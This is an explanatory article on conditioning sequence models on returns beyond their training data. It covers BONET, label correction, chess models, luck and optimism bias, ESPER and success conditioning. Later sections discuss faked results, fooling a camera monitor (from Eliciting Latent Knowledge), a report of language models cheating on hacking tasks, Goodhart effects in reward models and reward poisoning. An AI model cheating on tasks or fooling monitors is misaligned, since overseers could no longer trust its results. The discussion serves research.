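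Kumar and Levine also considered the case where the program can measure the designs it proposes. In that case, they pair designs, mostly taken from the data, with made-up scores higher than any recorded, and train a copy of the model on these pairs. Unlike the inflated targets of Nguyen and colleagues, these scores are meant to encourage exploration, since the next measurement will show whether a guess was bad.

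*Generative Pretraining for Black-box Optimization* (Mashkaria, Krishnamoorthy and Grover, 2022) brought the problem closer to the Decision Transformer with a method called BONET. A dataset of designs has no natural order, so BONET draws samples of designs from it and sorts each sample from the lowest score to the highest. A transformer then learns to continue these sequences, so the trend it extends was created by the sorting.

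Each design in a sequence has a regret budget, which serves as the return-to-go. A design's regret is the difference between its score and the best achievable score, and its budget is the sum of the regrets from that design to the end of the sequence. If the best achievable score is 10 and three designs score 4, 7 and 9, their regrets are 6, 3 and 1 and their budgets are 10, 4 and 1. A user who wants excellent designs asks for a budget near zero. Because regret depends on the best achievable score, BONET needs an estimate of that score in advance, although it still performed well across a fairly wide range of estimates.

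Small budgets occur in training, but only near the end of a sequence, when few designs remain. BONET starts with a recorded half-sequence and conditions the other half on a very small budget. The training data may contain that budget, but not with half the sequence still to come.

Mashkaria and colleagues first tried BONET on Branin, a two-variable test function whose maximum is −0.398. They drew 5,000 random points and removed the best 10%, which left a best value of −6.119. The best of BONET's 128 proposals averaged −1.79 over five runs, about three-quarters of the way from −6.119 to the maximum. The obvious method, which improves a point against a learned score predictor, averaged −3.953 and varied much more between runs.

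Two further checks on Branin link the gain to the request. In the first, lowering the budget while keeping everything else fixed produced better designs. In the second, the total regret obtained over a whole sequence stayed close to the total requested, even well outside the narrow range of starting budgets in the training data. This is better evidence for the trend view than Seaquest, because the result keeps closely matching the request beyond the training data. But Branin is a smooth function of two variables, which makes extrapolation unusually easy.

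They then used Design-Bench, a collection of harder design problems. They tried budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for the remaining 64 designs, each of which amounted to requesting nearly optimal scores for all 64. The results are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores in a larger, hidden dataset.

| Task | Best in the data | Best proposal | Median proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence of 8 bases | 0.439 | 0.975 | 0.505 |
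| DNA sequence of 10 bases | 0.467 | 0.681 | 0.496 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.437 | 0.369 |
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.976 | 0.819 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.954 | 0.907 |
| Drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.654 | 0.630 |
| Neural network design | 0.436 | 0.724 | 0.571 |

Testing 256 proposals (128 for the neural network task) and keeping the best would produce some improvement by chance. Chance less easily explains the median score, which was higher than the best score in the data on six of the seven tasks.

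Even so, a method can beat the data on this benchmark without conditioning on a score. Ordinary gradient ascent reached 0.981 on the shorter DNA task, and its median superconductor scored 0.463 against BONET's 0.369. The hidden datasets contain much better designs than the data given to the methods, so designs above the observed maximum were known to exist. BONET had the best average rank of the eight methods compared, which suggests that conditioning is a competitive way to find such designs.

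### Stitching on a five-point graph

Mashkaria and colleagues attribute part of BONET's success to stitching, which means joining pieces of recorded sequences. Stitching could explain how BONET produces a whole sequence better than any in training, but it can't produce a single design that scores above every recorded design. In games, where a result depends on many steps, stitching can beat the best recorded result using only recorded steps.

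Return conditioning is often bad at it. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2023), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, illustrate the problem with a small graph, and the following version works the same way. An agent starts at S and wants to reach the goal G. Every step costs 1 point, except that a step into the failure state F costs 10. There are two recorded episodes:

- S → C → M → G, with a return of −3
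- S → M → F, with a return of −11

The best route is S → M → G, with a return of −2. Both of its steps are in the records, but no episode contains the whole route. An agent asked for −3 copies the first episode and takes the detour through C. An agent asked for −2 has no matching episode to copy from S. If it extends the trend, the higher request will make it choose the detour even more confidently, because going to C came with a higher return in the records than going straight to M.

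The problem is the label on the first step of the second episode, which is −11 because of what the agent did next, even though the step to M was good. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, avoids this by estimating the best total still available after each action. The agent can reach G from M for −1, so going from S to M is worth −2, and going from S to C is worth −3.

Yamagata and colleagues use such estimates to correct the labels before training a Decision Transformer. Working backwards through each episode, they replace the recorded return from a state whenever the estimated value is higher:

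| Recorded step | Original return-to-go | Corrected return-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| S → C | −3 | −3 |
| C → M | −2 | −2 |
| M → G | −1 | −1 |
| S → M | −11 | −2 |
| M → F | −10 | −10 |

After the correction, a target of −2 at S has a match in the data and leads the agent to M. The remaining target there is −1, which leads it to G. The agent beats both recorded episodes with a target that is now within its training data.

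The test used a grid of 36 squares and 100 episodes of random movement, after the removal of an episode that came close to the best possible return. The ordinary Decision Transformer earned an average of 15.9 points, a cautious form of Q-learning earned 40.0, and the Decision Transformer with corrected labels earned 42.2. The random walks of Chen and colleagues probably produced better stitching because walkers left each point in every direction, so a good second step sometimes followed a good first one.

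### Chess models that beat their teachers

A model can also surpass everyone in its data by averaging out their mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on human games from the chess website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being shown the board or given the rules.

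Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above every player in their data. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data. The gains appeared only when Zhang and colleagues sampled moves at a low temperature.

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each move with the probability it learned. As the temperature falls towards zero, it plays the most probable move almost every time. Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move and the other 60% are split equally among six bad ones. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, like the players. Near zero, it plays the best move almost every time, because each bad move has a probability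 of only 10%.

A low temperature therefore acts like a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when all the experts face the same positions equally often, a model that learned their behaviour perfectly can't beat the best of them at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is the average of theirs. They also prove that a low temperature can help even with only one expert, if that expert's mistakes are random. But if 60% of players fall into the same trap, a low temperature makes the model fall into it every time.

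Lowering the 1000 model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was over 5 points in some positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removed occasional blunders. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its players disagreed less. In common positions, the recorded moves varied less as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between a 1500 and a 2000. If this is right, averaging eventually stops helping as the players improve, and a model needs some other way to surpass them.

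None of these models was given a condition beyond its training data. The training text contained no ratings, so nobody could ask for a player rated 2000. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

Lowering the temperature and raising the target can have the same effect or opposite effects. In the game of 100 choices, always making the most common choice earns 100 points, as does requesting a score of 100. But if 80% of players turn left at a fork and most of the high scores follow a right turn, a low temperature favors left while a high target favors right. To test whether a high target causes an improvement, an experiment should therefore hold the temperature fixed and vary only the target.

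*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the averaging effect with 100 simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but did little better than a single expert at a temperature of 1. The correct answer was usually the most common one because about 20 experts agreed on it, while the other 80 made scattered mistakes.

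They distinguish two further ways to surpass the experts. If people write mostly about what they know, a model can learn from the right specialist on each question, even when most people share the same misconception. A model may also combine facts even when no single expert knows all of them. The researchers test this with questions that require two linked facts from different experts. Because these questions are new to the model, the test is closer to extrapolation, but it still doesn't require a better outcome than any in the data.

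### Imitators that beat humans

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, arranges these effects in a mathematical model and adds two more. He imagines humans who each know the answers to a few questions and guess the rest, and a computer that learns to predict their answers. The computer can beat them in five ways:

- It averages out noise in their answers.
- It answers each question as a specialist would.
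- It interpolates between people with different knowledge.
- It starts with better assumptions about the world, and so finds patterns that they missed.
- It draws on tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments but can't state.

How impressive this is depends on the comparison. Under Cunningham's weakest standard, the computer must have a smaller error than people have on average. Under a stricter one, it must beat the best person across all questions, and under the strictest, it must beat whoever is best on each question. The computer can meet the first two standards through averaging and specialisation. To meet the third, it needs interpolation, better assumptions or tacit knowledge. In 2023 Cunningham found little clear evidence of a language model meeting this standard.

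Tacit knowledge helps to explain why scores are useful in offline design. People can often recognise a better result than they can produce, so their ratings contain information that is missing from their own work. Cunningham's example is a model trained on human ratings of summaries, whose own summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He notes that the human writers may have been aiming at something slightly different from what the raters wanted.

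Better assumptions come closest of the five to extending a trend. Suppose the training data contain centuries of astronomical observations with a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. A model that learned the cycle could predict positions after the last recorded date more accurately than anyone who recorded the observations.

The wording of the request would then matter. Cunningham suggests that a model asked where Venus will be on 16 June should give the answer a human would give, including any human error. If the prompt instead begins a report of where observers saw Venus on that date, the model should continue with its best prediction of what they saw. The second prompt could bring out knowledge that no human author had, because the model would be predicting what happened rather than somebody's opinion about it.

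## The view that the model infers a cause, beginning with luck

A model that predicts what happened must also infer how an extreme score came about, and in many games the most probable explanation is luck. Bayes' rule weights each action by how often the requested return followed it, whether or not the action was wise, so the model can play badly even if its predictions are all correct.

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) illustrates the difference with two people who buy lottery tickets. Both pick their favourite numbers and have the same expected prize, but only one wins. The paper splits a return into the part the agent's actions caused and the part outside its control. An ordinary return label is the sum of the two. If the records also include people who kept their money, a model asked for a million will buy a ticket, because everyone in the records who gained a million bought one.

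### A request for 300 points

One example is a game of three rounds. In each round, the player can accept a safe 10 points or take a gamble that pays 100 points with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 5 points on average, half as much as the safe action. The recorded players chose each action half the time.

The highest possible score is 300, from three winning gambles. In any one round, a recorded player gambles and wins with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the probability of scoring 300 is

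$$0.025^3 = \frac{1}{64{,}000}.$$

A dataset of 1,000 episodes has a 98.4% chance of containing no such score, and its best score will probably be 200 or 210. A request for 300 therefore conditions the model on a score beyond the data, although the request would have a definite answer with unlimited data.

A model that conditions perfectly on a score of 300 gambles in all three rounds. Nobody who takes the safe 10 points in any round can finish with 300, so the safe action has probability zero given that score. Gambling every round averages 15 points in total, which is less than the 30 points that safe play always earns and the 22.5 that the recorded players averaged.

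The first gamble fails 95% of the time. The agent then needs 300 points from two rounds that can yield at most 200. The conditional probability is 0/0 even with unlimited data, so Bayes' rule no longer defines an action. The average of 15 assumes the agent keeps gambling. If it switched to safe play after the first failure, it would average about 24.7, which is still below 30 because the first gamble yields 5 points less on average than safe play.

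An agent scores higher on average when given a lower target. Scores of 30, 120 and 210 require zero, one and two winning gambles, with safe play in the other rounds. An agent that carries out the matching plan to the end averages 30, 25 and 20 points. The best target is therefore 30, a tenth of the maximum, and one in eight recorded episodes reached it.

A network trained on 1,000 episodes might gamble three times without inferring anything about luck. Among episodes with no failed gambles, players who scored 30 points gambled in none of the three rounds, those who scored 120 gambled in one, and those who scored 210 gambled in two. Extending that trend to 300 points gives three gambles. The trend view and the luck view predict the same bad play, so a failure at a high target doesn't show which of them is right. An experiment to separate them would need a game in which skill explains the recorded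 scores but only a reckless move could plausibly produce a higher one.

Inferring luck doesn't always lead to bad play either. Suppose that each score is the player's skill plus luck, and that both follow bell curves, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_l^2$. A score $x$ points above the average then points to a player whose skill is above the average by

$$x\,\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_l^2}.$$

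If skill and luck vary equally, a model asked for 60 points above the average should play like someone 30 points above it. Raising the target keeps improving the play, but the gap between the requested score and the result grows. In the gambling game, the recorded players didn't differ in skill, and they could get a very high score only by making a bad bet.

### Optimism bias

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) named this problem optimism bias in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. A model has an optimism bias if it chooses the action with the best possible outcome over the action with the best average outcome. In their example, one action gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the other gives 6 or 4. The second is better by 5 points on average and also better in the worst case. But a Decision Transformer whose target is the highest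 recorded return, 10, will always take the first.

They tested this with a simulated car that follows another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and half the time it speeds away. The following car gets no advance information about which will happen. It earns reward for distance travelled and loses 100 points if it crashes. The training data, about 100,000 steps, came from controllers that ranged from cautious to aggressive, and some of them crashed.

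| Agent and target | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best recorded controller | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Best recorded controller | 78.6 | 100% |

When given the highest recorded return as its target, the model crashed every time the leading car braked. The best recorded returns must have come from episodes in which the leading car sped away, and the model drove as if that would happen again. This target was within the range of the training data, so luck can cause failures even when the target is no more extreme than the training data. Tuning the target by hand stopped the crashes, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best value quite arbitrary and expect it to be hard to choose without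 trial runs.

The effect was weaker in more realistic simulations. On town routes, the Decision Transformer with the highest recorded return as its target succeeded 92.0% of the time, against 95.3% for imitation, but its success rate varied by about 7 points between training runs. On a harder driving benchmark, it scored 63.4 with the same kind of target, against 51.7 for imitation. A high target also selects for competent driving, which presumably outweighed the harm from driving that relies on good luck on that benchmark.

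Villaflor and colleagues propose modeling the driver separately from everything else on the road. Their program then picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome. It scored 78.5 in the two-car test, about the same as the best recorded controller.

Better labels alone may not be enough. Yamagata and colleagues corrected return labels with Q-learning so that a Decision Transformer could join good parts of different episodes. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) reports tests of that method on a simulated mobile network. The method outperformed the others when there was little randomness but fell behind them when there was a lot, and it had difficulty following its target in both cases.

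### What the 2022 guarantee requires

With unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy falls short of its target by at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha+2)H^2$ on average, the limit that Yang and Zhang restate. It comes from a theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which rests on three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns the target return with probability at least $\alpha$, which must be above zero.
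- **Near determinism.** In every state, each action has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** The target $f$ falls by exactly the reward earned at each step, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$.

A condition beyond the data either violates the first assumption or makes $\alpha$ so small that the theorem's limit on the shortfall is usually too large to be useful. The other two assumptions still hold, because near determinism is a property of the environment and the program subtracts rewards whatever the target. In the gambling game, a request for 300 has $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1/64{,}000$. With scores divided by 100, because the theorem needs rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most about 28,800, while the highest return on this scale is 3.

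When nothing is random after the start, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy achieves any covered target exactly. If the target is also the best achievable return, the policy is optimal. Determinism rules out luck as an explanation for high returns, but the data can still lack examples of them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic game in which conditioning favours the better first move only for very high targets. If that game lasts 20 steps, fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion reaches such a target.

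In a random environment, there may be no good target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions, each of which either wins (a reward of 1) or loses (a reward of 0). Suppose the good action wins 90% of games and the bad one 10%, but the recorded players chose the good action only 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded wins. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and wins 50% of its games, when it could have won 90%. Asking for 0, the only other possible target, gives a worse result.

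### Taking luck out of the target

Paster, McIlraith and Ba's *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that more data doesn't solve the problem. Its simplest test has three actions, which the recorded agents chose equally often. One always gives 1 point, and another gives 1 point half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the episodes that returned 1 point came from this second action, so a model asked for 1 point chooses it a third of the time and averages −0.17.

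The gamble always wins in the episodes that returned 1 point, so a model trained to imitate them learns to act as if the odds were better than they are. Paster and colleagues prove that, when a goal has positive probability in the data, a conditioned policy achieves it reliably if and only if selecting the episodes that met the goal leaves the environment's odds unchanged. A good condition should therefore carry information about how the agent played but not about chance events.

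Their method, ESPER (short for "environment-stochasticity-independent representations"), builds such a condition in three stages:

1. One network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters, while a second uses the cluster to help predict the next state. Training rewards the first network for making these predictions worse and for keeping enough information to predict the agent's actions.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
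3. A Decision Transformer trains on the recorded actions as usual, with the cluster averages in place of the actual returns.

In the three-round game, ideal clusters would group the players by how often they gambled. The average score would be 30 points for players who never gambled, and 25, 20 and 15 for those who gambled once, twice and three times. Each player's label is their group's average, so somebody who won three gambles gets the same label, 15, as somebody who lost three. A user who asks for the highest label, 30, gets safe play with no gambles.

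But correcting for luck puts 300 far above every label, and unlimited data wouldn't change that. A single return of 300 is rare, and no kind of recorded play earns that much on average. The training objective doesn't determine what the network would do at that target. If the network extended the trend, it would play safe, because higher labels now go with fewer gambles. Before the correction, the labels on the same records gave the opposite trend.

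Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and a cautious form of Q-learning. In their version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the agent earned 1 point if it made a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The data were 5 million steps from a random player and a trained expert. In Connect Four, a win earned 1 point and a loss −1, against an opponent that failed to place a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time. One of the recorded players always dropped its pieces in that column, a crude strategy that could win by luck. The figures are the best average score each method reached, out of a maximum of 1.

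| Task | Decision Transformer | Cautious Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain. Paster and colleagues list it as 0.8 but say elsewhere that it can't exceed 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. ESPER scored higher than either figure. On 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all the data than with 5% of it, as one would expect if luck was the problem.

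ESPER also followed its target more closely. On 2048, users could set it to win from 30% to 80% of games, roughly the range of skill among the recorded players. Paster and colleagues claim this close match only for targets within the learned averages. The method also needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the clusters it finds.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that two very different ways of playing can have the same average return, in which case ESPER blends them into one policy. They also point out that ESPER doesn't account for randomness in the rewards themselves. Their alternative replaces the target return with a learned code $z$ that summarises the rest of the episode. During training, a penalty pushes the code towards containing no information about the next reward $r_t$ or the next state $s_{t+1}$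 beyond what the history and the current action already provide:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0.$$

MI stands for mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other. The code can still describe what the agent will do. At test time, the program draws many codes from a distribution learned from the data, estimates the average return for each, and uses the code with the highest estimate.

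The user therefore never specifies a return, so they can't ask for one beyond the data in the usual way. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy earns, on average, the return predicted for its code, but like the other guarantees, this one covers only codes that have positive probability in the data.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the two-action problem in which the recorded players rarely chose the good action. With 1,000 samples, it came close to the best possible result at every setting, while return conditioning chose the two actions equally often. On FrozenLake, a grid where the agent often slips sideways, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over imitation when the data were poor, but the new method still learned reasonable policies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve stitching.

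### The case for imitating success

In the two-action problem, the conditioned model wins 50% of its games. That is far short of the possible 90%, but almost three times the recorded players' 18%. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Daniel Russo proves that imitating successes never makes success less likely.

In his setting, every episode either succeeds or fails. The success-conditioned policy $\pi_+$ takes each action as often as the recorded agents took it in that state in episodes that went on to succeed. Let $V(s)$ be the behaviour policy's probability of success from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the same probability once the agent has taken action $a$. At every state,

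$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-V(s)}{V(s)} \;=\; \chi^2\bigl(\pi_+\,\|\,\beta\bigr) \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}.$$

The left side is the relative gain from choosing one action with the new policy and then continuing as before. The middle term measures how far the new policy has moved from the behaviour policy $\beta$, using the chi-squared divergence $\sum_a \beta(a)\,(\pi_+(a)/\beta(a)-1)^2$ at each state. This divergence is large when the new policy often takes actions that $\beta$ rarely takes. The right side, which Russo calls action-influence, measures how much the recorded agents' choices affected their chances of success. In the two-action problem all three equal 1.78, which matches the 178% rise in the success rate, from 0.18 to 0.50.

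Russo also shows that $\pi_+$ exactly maximises a first-order estimate of the improvement, subject to a limit on the chi-squared change. The action-influence in the data determines that limit. From any state, the new policy's relative improvement in overall success rate is at least the action-influence. Since action-influence can't be negative, exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

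Conditioning on success may barely raise the success rate. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the recorded agents chose them evenly, a policy conditioned on success takes the better one 50.5% of the time. The success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always taking the better action. For this reason, Russo describes the method as conservative.

The theorem is consistent with the three-round game, even though conditioning on 300 points cut the average score there from 22.5 to 15. The theorem concerns the probability of success, which here means scoring 300. Conditioning makes the agent always gamble, which raises that probability from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 8,000.

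To improve the average score itself, one can count each episode as a success with a probability proportional to its return. Russo's guarantee then applies to the expected return. In the three-round game, this would be a small improvement, raising the share of safe first moves from 50% to 56%.

Counting every return above a threshold as a success can do better than this or much worse. Russo's example has 100 slot machines, which the recorded player used equally often. One reliably pays about 0.9. The others average 0.5 but tend to pay close to either 0 or 1. The reliable machine pays more than 0.8 about 92% of the time, and a typical volatile one does so about 30% of the time, so a threshold of 0.8 strongly favours the reliable machine. With a threshold of 0.99, the figures fall to about 1.5% for the reliable machine and 6% for a typical volatile one. The conditioned policy then picks the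 volatile machines more often than the recorded player did, and its average return falls below the player's.

None of this extends to returns that no agent has achieved. Russo assumes that success is possible, however unlikely, from every unfinished state under the behaviour policy. He needs this assumption because $\pi_+$ is 0/0 when there are no successes. Similarly, a network trained on 1,000 episodes with no score of 300 has no successes to learn from. Russo's result for imperfectly trained networks doesn't help, because it measures their error on successful episodes. $\pi_+$ also takes only actions that the recorded agents took.

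Repeating the process with fresh episodes removes some of these limits. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated exact success conditioning converges to the best policy available from the actions that the first policy sometimes took. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, it takes about 230 rounds before the policy chooses the better one 99% of the time. The final policy can be far better than the first, although each round imitates only successes that the previous policy could achieve. Brun and Sun assume that the first policy has a positive expected return from every state, and the process can't improve behaviour in states where it doesn't.

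A request for 400 points in the three-round game could never meet that requirement, because even three winning gambles yield only 300. Running more episodes would never produce a success to imitate. Luck can't explain a score of 400, so the cause would have to lie outside the rules of the game, such as a falsified record.

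## The view that the likeliest explanation is a faked or manipulated result

If a game allows at most 300 points, a recorded score of 400 can be explained by a typing error, a broken counter, or a player bribing the scorekeeper. These could also explain a recorded score of 300, and unlike luck, they don't become much less likely as the score rises.

A model can explain an extreme result as faked because the user's prompt is an observation conditional, which fixes what the record shows but not what happened. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) introduces the term and illustrates it with an example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a model learns to predict the camera's images. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the lens, the image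 can look exactly as it did before. Conditioning the model on an image of the diamond therefore leaves open whether the diamond is in the vault.

For a language model, the camera is the process that turns events in the world into training text. Someone writes about an event, a website publishes the account, and a program collects and filters the page. Hubinger and colleagues picture the model inferring which states of the world most likely produced the text in its prompt, which they call back inference. Labelling each text with its date and web address would narrow the possibilities, but a label is also an observation that someone could have faked.

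Suppose a camera films a vault that has only ever held one diamond. An image of one diamond is good evidence that the diamond is there, because thieves rarely put a screen in front of the camera to fake the image. An image of a hundred diamonds is much weaker evidence that the vault holds a hundred, because faking the image is easier than finding 99 more diamonds.

### A trial in which every patient recovers

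Suppose a prompt consists of the title and abstract of a clinical trial in which a new drug cured all 2,000 patients of a cancer that usually kills. The user hopes the model will go on to name the drug and describe how to make it. But the abstract could also come from a fraudulent paper, a novel, an advertisement or a hoax. A competent fraudulent paper would give doses, side effects and a chemical structure, much as an honest one would, so the user couldn't tell from the text which kind the model had predicted.

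Hubinger and colleagues encountered a mild version of this with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model replied that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming an AI safety research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They point out that this prompt produced an article claiming to solve the problem, which may not have been the model's best attempt at solving it. They tried each prompt only once, on a model that had been trained further after learning to predict text, so the example only illustrates the difficulty.

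They also list ways a record can mislead without fraud. An announcement of a definitive textbook could be an April Fools' joke. A video with subtle violations of physics could be an animated film. If the condition is unlikely enough, the model may even treat the text as a prompt written by someone trying to extract a prediction, and continue it as a longer prompt.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes the general pattern as selection by likelihood. A model asked for a world with a lot of paperclips will describe somebody buying them in a shop. The post's second example comes from a work of fan fiction, in which a character can send notes back in time. He resolves to alter any note from his future self that lacks the right password. A history in which the note contains the password is consistent with this plan, but so is a simpler one in which the note reads "Do not mess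 with time" and he sends the same words back.

### The score at which fakery becomes likelier

Hubinger and colleagues describe a good predictor as weighing one improbability against another. To see how that might come out, suppose honest scores in a game follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. One record in 100,000 is a fake, and fakers enter any score from 0 to 200 with equal probability. For a recorded score $x$, the two explanations have weights

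$$\underbrace{0.99999\cdot\frac{1}{10\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-(x-50)^2/200}}_{\text{honest}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{0.00001\cdot\frac{1}{200}}_{\text{fake}}.$$

The weight for a fake is the same at every score, while the weight for an honest result falls faster and faster as the score rises. The two weights are equal at a score of about 102. With 10,000 records, the best honest score is typically near 89.

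| Recorded score | Odds | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 400 to 1 for honest | 88.9 |
| 95 | 32 to 1 for honest | 93.6 |
| 100 | 3 to 1 for honest | 87.4 |
| 102 | about even | 77 |
| 105 | 5 to 1 for fake | 60 |
| 110 | 80 to 1 for fake | 51 |
| 150 | over $10^{15}$ to 1 for fake | 50 |

The last column assumes that players with faked records are no better than anyone else. A model that conditioned perfectly would play better as the target rose into the mid-nineties, which is beyond the data, and would then return to ordinary play as the target rose further. So in this game, fraud becomes the better explanation only once the target is about 13 points above the observed maximum.

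The rate of fakery has surprisingly little effect on where the crossover falls. If one record in 100 million were fake, the crossover would move from 102 to 114, and if one in 1,000 were, it would move to 92. Fakes can be much more common than that in real data. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) found cheating in 78 of 210 passes by language models on computer-hacking tasks. Those tasks are graded pass or fail, not on a scale, but if the same 37% of game records were fake, the crossover would be at 73, well below the best honest score.

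A user can make an honest result more probable by adding observations to the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest including news coverage, detailed analyses by other people and cryptographically signed endorsements. In the game, suppose an independent scorekeeper confirms 99% of true scores and 1% of fakes. Each confirmation then multiplies the odds in favour of an honest result by 99. For a score of 110, one confirmation makes the odds about even, and a second makes an honest result about 120 times likelier than a fake. A score of 150 would need eight confirmations. But the confirmations are also text in the prompt, so a single author could have invented all of them, and eight confirmations are no stronger evidence against that than one.

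### Which tail is thicker

The crossover at 102 depends on assuming that honest scores follow a bell curve, which makes extreme honest scores very rare. If honest scores have the same mean and standard deviation but their probability falls off exponentially on both sides, the crossover moves to 150, and at 110 the odds are 290 to 1 in favour of an honest result. With a still heavier tail, such as a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, there is no crossover, because an honest result is still 25 times more likely than a faked one at 200, the highest score that fakers enter.

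Ten thousand records with a best score of 89 would rule out both of these curves, since even the exponential one should produce about 20 scores above that. But the records could not rule out a small group of exceptional players. If one player in 100,000 belongs to a group that averages 110, with the same spread as everyone else, the records have a 90% chance of including no one from the group. At a score of 110, the group's existence would make an honest result eight times as likely as a fake, and it would move the crossover to about 130. A model's answer to a request for 110 would therefore depend on assumptions about players who are not in its training data.

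The scores that fakers produce matter just as much, and fakers usually want to be believed. If their scores follow a bell curve with mean 80 and standard deviation 5, an honest result is more likely than a fake at every score. The odds in favour of an honest result are lowest at 90, where they are still more than 120 to 1. A broken counter is a better explanation for an absurdly high score than a careful cheat.

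Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this dependence on tails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the recorded score as the true value $V$ plus an error $X$ and condition on the sum being at least $t$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with the true value, then

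$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

An extremely high threshold then selects only for error, and the average true value is no better than without conditioning. For this to happen, the error must be subexponential, meaning that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential curve and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without bound as the threshold $t$ increases. Bell curves for skill and luck meet these conditions, so a higher target kept improving play when luck was the only source of error.

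Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, networks that learn to predict how people would rate a text. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts from a chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about errors that occur once in a million texts. The theorems about conditioning also assume that error is independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say this seems not to hold in practice.

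### What the model has to know

If one record in 100,000 is fake, a set of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no fakes. A network trained from scratch on a set without fakes has no basis for assigning any probability to fakery, so its response to a request for 110 has to come from its design or from a trend in the records. If fakes were common in the records, the network would learn that absurd scores go with ordinary play, even without any notion of fraud.

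*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) offers some evidence that networks can learn to discount false rewards. Its transformer reads a log of actions and rewards from an environment and infers the best action. During training, a population of adversaries corrupted the rewards while the transformer learned to find good actions anyway. It then outperformed the comparison methods in new environments where the rewards were also corrupted. But the transformer was trained on many corrupted logs, and it was not conditioned on an unusually high return.

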